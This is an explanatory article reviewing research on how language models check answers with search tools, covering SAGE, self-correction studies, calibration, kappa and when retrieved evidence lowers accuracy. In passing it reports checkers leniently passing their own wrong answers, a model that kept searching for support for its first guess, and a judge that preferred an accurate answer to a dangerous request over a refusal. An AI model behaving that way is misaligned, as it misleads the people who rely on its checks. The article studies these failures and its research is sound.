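# Checking language-model answers with search tools: when retrieval helps, when it harms, and how verification loops fail

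## How a model checks an answer with a search tool

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes answers from patterns it learned in training, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. A common safeguard is a second pass, in which a model reads a question and a finished answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Companies use this check to filter replies before users see them, and researchers use it to grade test results.

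The second pass can run closed-book, using only the model's memory, or with a search tool, which lets the model send queries to a search engine and read the results. The model that judges the answer is the checker, also called a verifier, judge or critic. It assesses a candidate answer and gives a verdict of correct, incorrect or undecided. In a self-check, a model judges its own answer.

### One question, step by step

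Take the question "When did the present London Bridge open?" and the candidate answer "1894". The answer is wrong because the present London Bridge opened in 1973. Tower Bridge, which many visitors mistake for London Bridge, opened in 1894.

The checker must first decide whether to search. If it relies on memory, and its memory contains the same mix-up that produced the answer, it will accept 1894 without searching. Searching is also risky because bad results can overturn a sound judgement.

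The model then writes a search query. It can leave the answer out, as in "Present London Bridge opening year", or include its candidate answer, as in "London Bridge 1894". If it includes the answer, the search engine will favour pages that contain both terms, many of them about Tower Bridge, which opened in 1894.

For each result, the search engine returns a snippet with a title, an address and a line or two of text. Suppose three snippets give the years 1973, 1831 and 1894. The current London Bridge opened in 1973, and the previous one, now in Arizona, opened in 1831. The 1894 date belongs to Tower Bridge and comes from a travel blog that labels a photograph of it as London Bridge. Treating facts about two different people, places or events as facts about one is called conflation. A page can also be about the right bridge but give the wrong date. A snippet is often too short to tell these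 errors apart, so the checker opens a page.

Because a model can take in only so much text at once, many systems have it summarize long pages and carry the summaries forward instead, a step known as context compression. If a summary shortens "the previous London Bridge opened in 1831" to "London Bridge opened in 1831", no later step can restore the word "previous" unless the checker returns to the source.

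The checker then assesses whether the evidence supports the candidate answer, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the answer is still open, the checker writes another query; otherwise it stops. Ending the search at the travel blog would be premature stopping, which means stopping before the evidence can settle the question. Searching for too long is also a problem, because each round brings in more pages about more bridges. These repeated rounds of querying, reading and assessing, ending in a verdict, are the checking loop. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) ran this loop for three rounds on snippets alone.

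The model can still make mistakes when it reaches a verdict. Even with the right page, it may misread the page or fall back on memory, and a search may leave it more confident than the evidence warrants. It can also abstain, giving no verdict and passing the case to a person or another model. Finally, the system shows the answer, withholds it or replaces it, and the replacement may be worse than the original.

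To find out which step failed, researchers sometimes skip the search and give the checker gold evidence, meaning documents they know settle the question. If the checker still accepts 1894, the search did not cause the error.

### Measuring a checker

A checker errs by either accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). The table shows an invented batch of 100 answers, 70 of them correct and 30 wrong. The checker reports a confidence level with each verdict.

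| Verdict | Stated confidence | Answers | Actually correct | Actually wrong | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Correct | 70% | 25 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 95% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Incorrect | 70% | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 70 | 30 | 81 |

The checker passed 12 of the 30 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 40%. It rejected 7 of the 70 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. Of the 75 answers it passed, 12 were wrong, or 16%. This figure is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, but its denominator is all passed answers rather than all wrong answers.

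Overall the checker was right 81 times, whereas a checker that passed every answer would have been right 70 times. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The checker labels 75% of answers correct, and 70% are actually correct, so its labels would match the true ones by chance in 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 of cases. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.525, compared with 0 for the checker that passes everything.

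Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If the same checker still accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, but the batch has 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, raw agreement rises to 88.5% and kappa falls to about 0.29. Roughly three out of four rejected answers are now correct, so a checker that helps with a weak model's answers can be a hindrance with a strong model's.

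Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. At 70% confidence, the checker was right 28 times out of 40, which is exactly 70%. At 95% confidence, it was right 53 times out of 60, or 88%, so it was overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level, is 4 percentage points.

### Whose answer, and what the search is for

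A checker that shares the answering model's gaps is likely to share its mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checks with checks on other models, from the same family and from different ones, using open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled their own output. Lu and colleagues define a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct, and self-checks brought the smallest gain. In the invented batch, the gain is 84% − 70%, or 14 points, which is the improvement one could hope for by drawing new answers until the checker accepts one.

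*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated models' leniency toward their own errors from general leniency. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then checked their answers, accepting 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. Hiding the candidate answer and having the model solve the problem again helped little, because the model produced the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the model repeating its original misreading when it checks.

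Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose work the error appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen open models without special training in long reasoning recovered from the error roughly a third as often when it was in their own output. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was smaller but still large, at 41.4%. When errors that models had made naturally were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a candidate answer as another party's work takes little effort and is worth doing, but models still miss most natural errors.

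The pattern is less clear among stronger models. *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark for checking solutions to hard mathematics problems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so those errors may simply be harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct, whichever model had written it.

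Checking an answer with search differs from answering with search. A model that looked up London Bridge first would probably have found 1973, leaving no error to catch. If an experiment makes a model answer from memory and gives it a search engine only for the check, any improvement may come from access to search rather than from checking. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this comparison unfair if the aim is to learn whether correction improves on the best first answer the model could have given. The design is reasonable if only the final answer matters.

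### Why search came in

In early 2023 several groups reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of common-sense questions. Without it, a single round of review lowered its score to 38.1%. GPT-4 lost less, falling from 95.5% to 89.0% on school arithmetic after two rounds. Huang and colleagues used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside feedback. They concluded that it failed because the models could not judge their own reasoning, and they listed search engines among the outside sources that could help.

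The survey by Kamoi and colleagues a year later reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of papers. Models could usually fix an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they had trouble producing that feedback themselves. The survey found no convincing case of a model correcting its answers on general tasks with feedback from prompting alone. Correction did work with reliable external tools, or with extra training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples. It also worked unaided on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

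### What later studies found

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported better results in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, both for unaided methods and for those with outside help. One method, Reflexion, lowered average accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require joining several facts, by 11.2 points without tools and raised it by 7.2 points with them. A closer comparison on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less clear. An unaided method corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, while a method with search corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. But the extra corrections came from AQUA, which the benchmark lists under mathematics. On HotpotQA, where one would expect search to matter most, the two methods corrected almost the same share, and the method with search did better only because it spoiled fewer right answers. All these figures measure revised answers and don't directly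 measure how well a model judges whether an answer is right.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of where unaided correction helps. The study covered five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic problem that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. These values are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%. Across 23 other kinds of task, the average gain tended to be larger when answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Scores rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles but fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

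Some gains in the same experiments look less like the result of checking. On 200 expert-level multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because it corrected 30 wrong answers while changing 17 of its 27 right answers to wrong ones. The second answers were more accurate overall, but they are hardly evidence that the model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

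Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives these two movements names. The harm rate is the share of right answers that revision spoils, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The change in accuracy follows from them:

change = (1 − starting accuracy) × recovery rate − starting accuracy × harm rate

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if a model starts above about 87%. Across 29 open-weight models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

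Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) point out in *The Calibration Floor* that grading software marks a response wrong if it cannot find an answer in the text, so a reported gain may come merely from the second pass stating the answer legibly. In their five small tests on two large models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points, and none of the rise came from questions where both answers were readable. This may explain Zhang's most striking gain, in which Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on school arithmetic. Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 81.6% on that problem set before any correction, so Zhang's low starting score suggests cut-off or unreadable answers more than bad arithmetic.

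Most of these models are weaker than the best of late 2026, but stronger models do not clearly benefit more from a separate self-check. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest of three models, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%, probably because the strongest model's few errors were the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that models trained in long reasoning already check themselves as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

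A model checking its answer without tools has the least to work with when the question is factual. It can test a Sudoku solution against the rules, and it can often redo a sum, but the answer "1894" contains nothing that shows whether it is the right year for London Bridge. Lu and colleagues found that checking produced smaller gains on questions of knowledge than on mathematics and logic. Their explanation is that verifying a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. A model that lacks this knowledge has to get it from another source.

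## What search adds to a check

Badshah and colleagues built SAGE to give a checker such an outside source, then removed parts of it to measure what each contributed. The final version of their paper, published in July 2026, covers short factual answers. Its main experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The paper shortens GPT-4o-mini to "GPT-4o", so readers can easily mistake GPT-4o-mini's results for those of the larger model.

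### How SAGE works

One model does all the writing and judging in SAGE, with separate instructions for each job. A round has four steps:

1. **Query.** In the first round the model writes a search query from the question alone, without using the candidate answer. In later rounds it also has its previous query, the evidence so far and its latest notes, and it looks for whatever is still missing.
2. **Search.** A search service called Serper returns up to three snippets.
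3. **Summary.** The model condenses the snippets into a short, neutral summary and mentions any conflict between them.
4. **Reflection.** The model compares the summary with the candidate answer. It notes whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves it open, and what it still needs to find out.

SAGE stores the query, summary and reflection from each round in a memory that only grows. It always runs three rounds, even if the first one settles the question. The model then reads the collected summaries and reflections and gives a verdict of true or false, with a reason.

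Under the verdict instructions, if the evidence is inconclusive, the model may accept the answer based on its own memory, provided it is confident. Otherwise, it should reject the answer or state that it has too little information. Since the output can only be true or false, missing evidence tends to count against an answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball. The candidate answer was 15 August 2012, the date of Félix Hernández's perfect game. SAGE's first search found a later one, by Domingo Germán on 28 June 2023. The model flagged the candidate answer as out of date, searched for perfect games after 2012 and rejected the answer.

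### What each part contributes

Badshah and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of five public question sets. Three graduate researchers also labelled the answers by hand for two of the sets, HotpotQA and AmbigQA. Questions in AmbigQA often have more than one reasonable reading. The raters worked mainly from reference answers and could look things up when unsure.

The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on its own answers agreed with the majority of the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa.

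| Self-check by GPT-4o-mini | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three full rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search brought about half of the total gain on AmbigQA and more than 60% of it on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues credit the next gain to reflection, which leads the model to reject answers it would otherwise have accepted based on off-topic snippets. But they added the summary and the reflection together, so the test can't show whether the summary helps. Summaries can also lose details that the verdict depends on.

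The two extra rounds added 0.17 on AmbigQA but only 0.06 on HotpotQA, even though a HotpotQA question often needs a second search to find its second fact.

The kappa of 0.91 is the highest in the study's main comparison, and Gemini also reached it when checking GPT-4o-mini's answers. Each of the three models checked its own answers and those of the other two, which makes nine pairings on each question set, and search raised kappa in every pairing. Average kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.72 on AmbigQA and from 0.27 to 0.59 on HotpotQA.

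The 0.91 is also surprisingly high for a smaller model working from search snippets. When Badshah and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same AmbigQA answers with the reference answers in front of it, its kappa with the human raters was only 0.70. Measured against GPT-4's grades instead, the self-check's agreement rises with search from about 0.29 to about 0.64, which is still a large gain but well short of perfect agreement.

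### Why unaided checkers accept too much

Without search, GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of its own HotpotQA answers, although GPT-4 graded only 50% of them as right. With SAGE, it accepted 48%. The caption in the final paper labels these figures verdict accuracy, but the paper gives different accuracy figures elsewhere. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), an earlier version of the study, presents the figures above as the scores each checker gave the candidate, which fits reading them as the share of answers accepted.

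On that reading, the two kinds of error follow from the published figures. Without search, the HotpotQA verdicts were 63% accurate, so 37 in every 100 were wrong. The checker accepted 77 answers when 50 were right, so false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by 27. That makes 32 false acceptances and 5 false rejections. In other words, the checker passed 32 of the 50 wrong answers and rejected 5 of the 50 right ones. The same calculation for all five question sets gives these approximate rates:

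| GPT-4o-mini checking itself | Answers right | False acceptance, no search | False acceptance, SAGE | False rejection, no search | False rejection, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 63% | 62% | 23% | 11% | 13% |
| FreshQA (recent events) | 45% | 70% | 31% | 6% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 64% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| NQ-Open (real Google queries) | 54% | 74% | 42% | 2% | 12% |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 80% | 60% | 53% | 3% | 4% |

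Rounding in the published figures could move these rates by a few points, especially on TriviaQA, where few answers were wrong. Even so, without search the checker passed more than half of the wrong answers on every set. Search lowered that share on all of them, by a lot on four and slightly on TriviaQA. It also led the checker to reject more right answers on every set, so search works partly by making the checker stricter.

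Badshah and colleagues give several reasons why a checker without search is so lenient. Its knowledge may be out of date, which would explain the high rate on FreshQA. It may favour long, detailed answers, change its verdict with small changes in the prompt, or invent evidence for a verdict. Another, simpler reason is probably that a model has to recall something that contradicts an answer to reject it from memory, but can accept a plausible answer without recalling anything. When a candidate model answered that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, the checkers without search accepted the answer, while SAGE found sources that named Melonie Daniels.

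A model's leniency toward its own answers explains only some of this. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76% of GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers, almost the same share as of its own, and both models were right half the time. Gemini did show this leniency on AmbigQA. Without search, its kappa was 0.57 to 0.58 on the other two models' answers and 0.26 on its own. With search, its kappa on its own answers rose to 0.67, about the same as its 0.66 on GPT-3.5's.

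Newer models and supplied documents don't remove the leniency either. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade answers from a chatbot that helps students with university policies. Although GPT-5.4 was given the passages the chatbot had retrieved, its average correctness score was 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from human raters. Its kappa with the human raters was only 0.14 for correctness, but 0.40 for whether the answers were faithful to the passages. An answer can be faithful to a passage and still be wrong if the passage is incomplete or irrelevant.

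### Where the gains shrink

Search raised checkers' agreement with GPT-4's grades in 41 of the 45 combinations of candidate model, checker and question set. The largest rise was on FreshQA, where agreement for GPT-3.5's check of its own answers went from 51% to 79%. Agreement stayed level in two combinations and fell slightly in two. Three of these four were on TriviaQA, where GPT-4o-mini's self-check stayed at 86% and Gemini's checks fell from 84% to 82% on GPT-3.5's answers and from 81% to 80% on GPT-4o-mini's. TriviaQA covers widely known facts that models tend to remember, so search had less to correct.

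In *TALE*, more rounds of search helped only up to a point. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, results dipped slightly at two rounds, peaked at three and declined at four. Badshah and colleagues attribute the dip to follow-up queries that wandered off topic, and the decline to a build-up of redundant and irrelevant sources. They report the decline at four rounds for every model they tested.

The choice of search engine made a large difference. Three rounds with Brave instead of Serper gave a kappa of 0.85 on AmbigQA and 0.71 on HotpotQA. With Tavily, another search service, the figures were 0.70 and 0.67. A single Tavily search on HotpotQA gave 0.36, no better than the 0.38 without search. Adding a summary and reflection to that one search raised it to 0.62. With Serper, the same addition raised kappa by only 0.06, so reflection seems to matter most when the search results are poor.

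Checking also improved when the model wrote its own search queries. Badshah and colleagues compared this with sending the original question to the search engine. They used macro-F1, which scores a checker separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. On GPT-4o-mini's AmbigQA answers, model-written queries raised macro-F1 from 0.84 to 0.96. In the other five comparisons, the gain was between 0.02 and 0.06. Sending only the original question removed both the model's first query and its follow-ups, so the test doesn't show which of them helped.

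SAGE needs a capable model to run it. The small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B reached a kappa of only 0.30 on GPT-4o-mini's HotpotQA answers, lower than GPT-4o-mini achieved without search. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, reached 0.53. Mistral 7B, checking GPT-3.5's answers, scored 0.59 on AmbigQA and 0.33 on HotpotQA. Mistral often failed to follow the required output format, and on longer questions the accumulated notes exceeded its input limit.

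The results were otherwise stable. A second run on another day gave the same macro-F1 on both hand-labelled sets, and removing the worked examples from the prompts lowered the score by at most 0.03.

### Where SAGE and the raters disagreed

Badshah and colleagues took 100 cases from AmbigQA and HotpotQA in which SAGE's verdict differed from the human majority's and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share | What happened |
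|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 32% | The evidence was accurate, but the model misread it or drew the wrong conclusion |
| Misread question | 23% | The model misunderstood the question and wrote poor queries |
| Hallucination | 13% | The evidence was unclear, and the model fell back on memory and made up a reason |
| Incomplete evidence | 15% | The searches did not find enough to settle the question |
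| Conflicting evidence | 7% | Sources disagreed, and the model leaned on earlier ones or weighed them badly |

The shares add up to 90%. The paper's appendix gives one example of each cause and doesn't account for the other ten cases.

Only 15% of the disagreements came from a plain lack of evidence. In a separate count of the queries in the same 100 cases, 77 of the first queries were on topic and 8 were off topic. Of the 199 follow-up queries that the researchers could classify, 13 were off topic. In most of these cases, then, SAGE searched on roughly the right topic but still reached a verdict that the raters disagreed with.

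The misread question shows how this can happen. It asks, awkwardly, when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened "before redevelopment". The candidate answer was 2022, the year the hospital reopened. SAGE's first search found the correct date, the original opening in 1978, and the model flagged the mismatch. Its next query included "redevelopment" and "2022", the results confirmed that the hospital had reopened that year, and the model accepted the wrong answer.

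Missing evidence led to the opposite error on a question about the film *Wing Chun*. The candidate answer stated that the actor Donnie Yen had won a wushu tournament several times. The searches confirmed that he was in the film but found nothing about the tournament, so SAGE rejected an answer that the raters had accepted.

Some of the disagreements may not be SAGE's mistakes. In the paper's example of hallucination, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appeared in *Scream 2*, and the candidate answer was Sarah Michelle Gellar. SAGE rejected that answer after finding that Laurie Metcalf had been in both. The paper counts this as a false rejection, but on the evidence it prints, the rejection was right. In another example, the paper counts it as an error that SAGE rejected Guglielmo Marconi as the first person to communicate by wireless telegraphy. That case is at least debatable,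 because SAGE had found reports of earlier demonstrations. The shares in the table are therefore best read as rough.

### Time and cost

A full SAGE check makes ten model calls (three in each round and one for the verdict) and three searches. On a sample of 50 AmbigQA questions, a full check with GPT-4o-mini took an average of 26.3 seconds per answer, compared with 3.2 seconds for a single search and verdict and 1.7 seconds for a check without search. The searches took only about 3 of the 26 seconds. Most of the rest was spent on model calls, which have to run one after another because each uses the output of the last.

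At April 2026 prices, a check cost about $0.0043, or $1.28 for 300 answers, which is cheap for grading a test set. The delay is also less of a problem there, because many checks can run at the same time, than when a user is waiting for a reply. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes searching only when the model is unsure of its closed-book verdict, which would reduce the delay.

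### How much depends on the baseline

In SAGE's main comparison, the check without search is a single model call with a fairly simple prompt. A better check without search would leave less for search to add. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be.

They studied a different kind of check, in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Guessing would be right half the time. In their fact-checking test, GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs of long factual answers to 100 prompts. The researchers then planted one to three errors, such as wrong names, numbers or dates, in one answer of each pair. The checker had to choose the answer without the planted errors.

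The fact-checking tool from Findeis and colleagues builds on SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 to check long answers. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and uses Google Search to check whether the relevant ones are supported. Findeis and colleagues dropped the relevance check because any false statement could matter when comparing two answers. By default, their tool runs up to three searches per fact. A model then chooses between the two answers, given the findings for both.

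When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simple prompt to pick the better text, it chose correctly 63% of the time without the fact-checking tool and 81% with it. They also tried a much more detailed prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, in which the model first writes its own response for comparison. With that prompt, GPT-4o was correct 78% of the time without the tool and 80% with it. Non-expert human annotators were correct about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

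The two results with search are so close because Findeis and colleagues reused one set of tool results and final decisions for both comparisons. The system returned to the original prompt only when it judged the tools unsuitable, which happened for 2.2% of these pairs. The difference between an 18-point gain and a 2-point gain therefore comes almost entirely from the baselines. Reporting only the simple prompt would have made search look far more valuable.

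This comparison leaves open whether the detailed prompt and search would work better together. Findeis and colleagues came closer to answering that when they gave GPT-4o tools for searching and running code, but without their own step-by-step procedure for using them. The tools did not notably improve results with either the simple prompt or the detailed one on any of four sets of tasks. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o also failed more often to give its choice in a form the software could read. How a model uses a search tool seems to matter as much as whether it has one, at least for models of that generation.

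The tools also failed to help, or did harm, on several other kinds of task. These results come mostly from running code rather than from search, but the pattern is relevant to both:

- On school arithmetic problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with tools. The versions with tools were right only about 56% of the time.
- On simple programming tasks, GPT-4-class models were already right more than 97% of the time without tools. Adding tools lowered the scores by up to 9 points, possibly because the code-running step introduced errors of its own.
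- On general chat and safety tasks, which the tools were not designed for, scores fell by up to about 2 points. In 9 of 30 failures that the researchers inspected, the model had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one, when the right choice was the reply that refused.

The largest gains came on difficult programming problems, where the detailed prompt alone picked the correct program only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The version with tools reached 72%. Running a program produces information that the model couldn't reliably work out by reading the code. Search can do the same for a fact the model doesn't know, but it adds little when the model already judges well.

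SAGE's gains look different against two stronger closed-book checks that Badshah and colleagues tried, both decided by majority vote. In one, GPT-4o-mini gave ten separate verdicts on each answer. In the other, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B gave one verdict each.

| Check on GPT-4o-mini's answers | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One closed-book verdict | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten closed-book verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
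| Majority of three models, closed-book | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SAGE, three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search did only slightly better than the vote of three models. SAGE's full loop still did clearly better, and extra computation alone can't explain the difference, because the majority of ten verdicts also uses ten model calls.

Badshah and colleagues didn't test a closed-book prompt as detailed as ArenaHard's. Such a prompt might help less in a self-check than it did for Findeis and colleagues, who used errors that people had planted. A model that writes its own response first has a fair chance of avoiding a planted error, but it may repeat an error it made itself, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images.

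## Deciding whether to search at all

Search made SAGE's checkers stricter, which helped because they had been accepting most of the wrong answers. With a better checker or a worse search engine, the extra strictness can cause more errors than it prevents.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a share *a* of the answers is right before the check. With *r* for Zhang's harm rate (right answers spoiled) and *c* for the recovery rate (wrong answers repaired), Zhang's formula gives:

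final accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The check helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, so (1 − a)c has to be greater than ar. Solving for a gives the break-even point:

a = c / (r + c)

The check raises accuracy if the model starts below this point and lowers it if the model starts above.

Suppose a check repairs half of the wrong answers (c = 0.5) and spoils 6% of the right ones (r = 0.06). If half of the answers start out right, accuracy rises to 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.72. If 90% start out right, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.896, because in every 1,000 answers the check repairs 50 of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 54 of the 900 right ones. The check breaks even when about 89% of answers start out right (0.5 / 0.56). For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same check would have to spoil less than about 2.6% of the right answers to raise accuracy.

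The rule also works for verdicts, where a is the share of closed-book verdicts that are right, r is the chance that search overturns a right verdict, and c is the chance that search corrects a wrong one.

Repeating the check doesn't remove the limit. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a model repeatedly repairs a plan. They show that each round moves accuracy towards the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. In the example above, a model that starts at 50% rises to 72%, 82% and 86% and levels off at 89%, while a model that starts at 90% falls to 89%. This assumes r and c stay the same in every round. In practice c probably falls, because the errors that survive a round tend to be the harder ones.

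Both rates have to be measured, and they vary widely. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-70B spoiled 5.4% of its right answers on reading questions, whereas Wu and colleagues recorded rates of up to about 94% in their repair loops. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for three open-weight models that revised answers about company finances. The models were given the relevant documents and did no searching. Guo and colleagues counted the individual facts that a complete answer must state, rather than whole answers.

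| Question set | Missing facts repaired | Right facts spoiled | Revision pays if the share already right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinRank | 14.2% | 9.5% | 60% |
| Fin-RATE | 11.5% | 8.9% | 56% |
| FinQA (calculations) | 6.8% | 8.1% | 46% |

The break-even point differed more between question sets than between models on the same set. A break-even point measured on trivia questions therefore may not hold for calculations, even with the same model. A simpler instruction to check and revise also lowered all three models' accuracy on FinQA by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

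### A search tool that broke even

*NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that can be used to calculate r and c for a search tool. The study collected 252 questions that users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese photo-sharing platform, had asked about their own pictures, such as what was wrong with a pet or whether a piece of jewellery was genuine. The model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answered each question once from the picture and its memory, and also with tools for searching the web, opening pages and finding images. The model used search to answer the questions rather than to check finished answers, but r and c are calculated in the same way.

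| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 62 | 28 | 90 |
| Wrong without search | 33 | 129 | 162 |
| Total | 95 | 157 | 252 |

The starting accuracy was 90 out of 252, or 35.7%. Search made 28 of the 90 right answers wrong, so r is 31.1%, and corrected 33 of the 162 wrong ones, so c is 20.4%. The break-even point is therefore 39.6%. The model started just below that and gained 2 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 52.8%, the score of the best model in the study, would have dropped to about 46%. A stronger model would probably search better too, so the 46% figure is only illustrative.

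A split of 33 to 28 could easily be due to chance. Two runs of the same model without search would also disagree on some questions, so search didn't necessarily cause all 61 changes.

The same model gained 14 to 43 points from search on ten other sets of questions about images, which suggests that r and c depend heavily on what there is to find. There was very little to find for *NoteVQA*. Jiang and colleagues report that only 0.12% of 1,623 web searches (about two) and 5.7% of 334 page visits turned up useful evidence. When the model found nothing useful, it often kept looking for support for its first guess. A second copy of the model classified the 157 failed runs by cause and attributed 111 to this behavior. A copy of the same model is not the most reliable judge, but the figure is large enough to take seriously.

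The number of searches was not a useful sign that search would make an answer wrong. The model ran an average of 6.9 searches when search corrected a wrong answer and 7.1 when it made a correct answer wrong.

### When retrieved evidence is worse than none

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on fact-checking. Their systems classify each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence, and two of the four claim sets add a label for conflicting evidence. The claims come from sources such as news, social media and scientific experts, not from language models.

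Two Llama 3.1 models received each claim alone, then with passages that a keyword search had found in a fixed collection. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding those passages.

| Model | AVeriTeC (political and social claims) | SciFact (biomedical) | ClimateCheck (social media posts) | ClimateFEVER (climate claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
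| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |

On ClimateCheck, the retrieved passages did serious harm. The posts are full of slang and hashtags, while the collection is 394,000 scientific abstracts, so a search that matches words works poorly. Its top five results contained on average about 6% of the relevant abstracts.

Replacing the retrieved passages with gold evidence raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four sets. The models could evidently use good evidence, so Usmanova and colleagues identify retrieval as the main bottleneck.

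The problem persisted when the test was repeated with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. The prompt was identical each time.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved, with a second search if the model asked for one | 47.6% | 56.4% |
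| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

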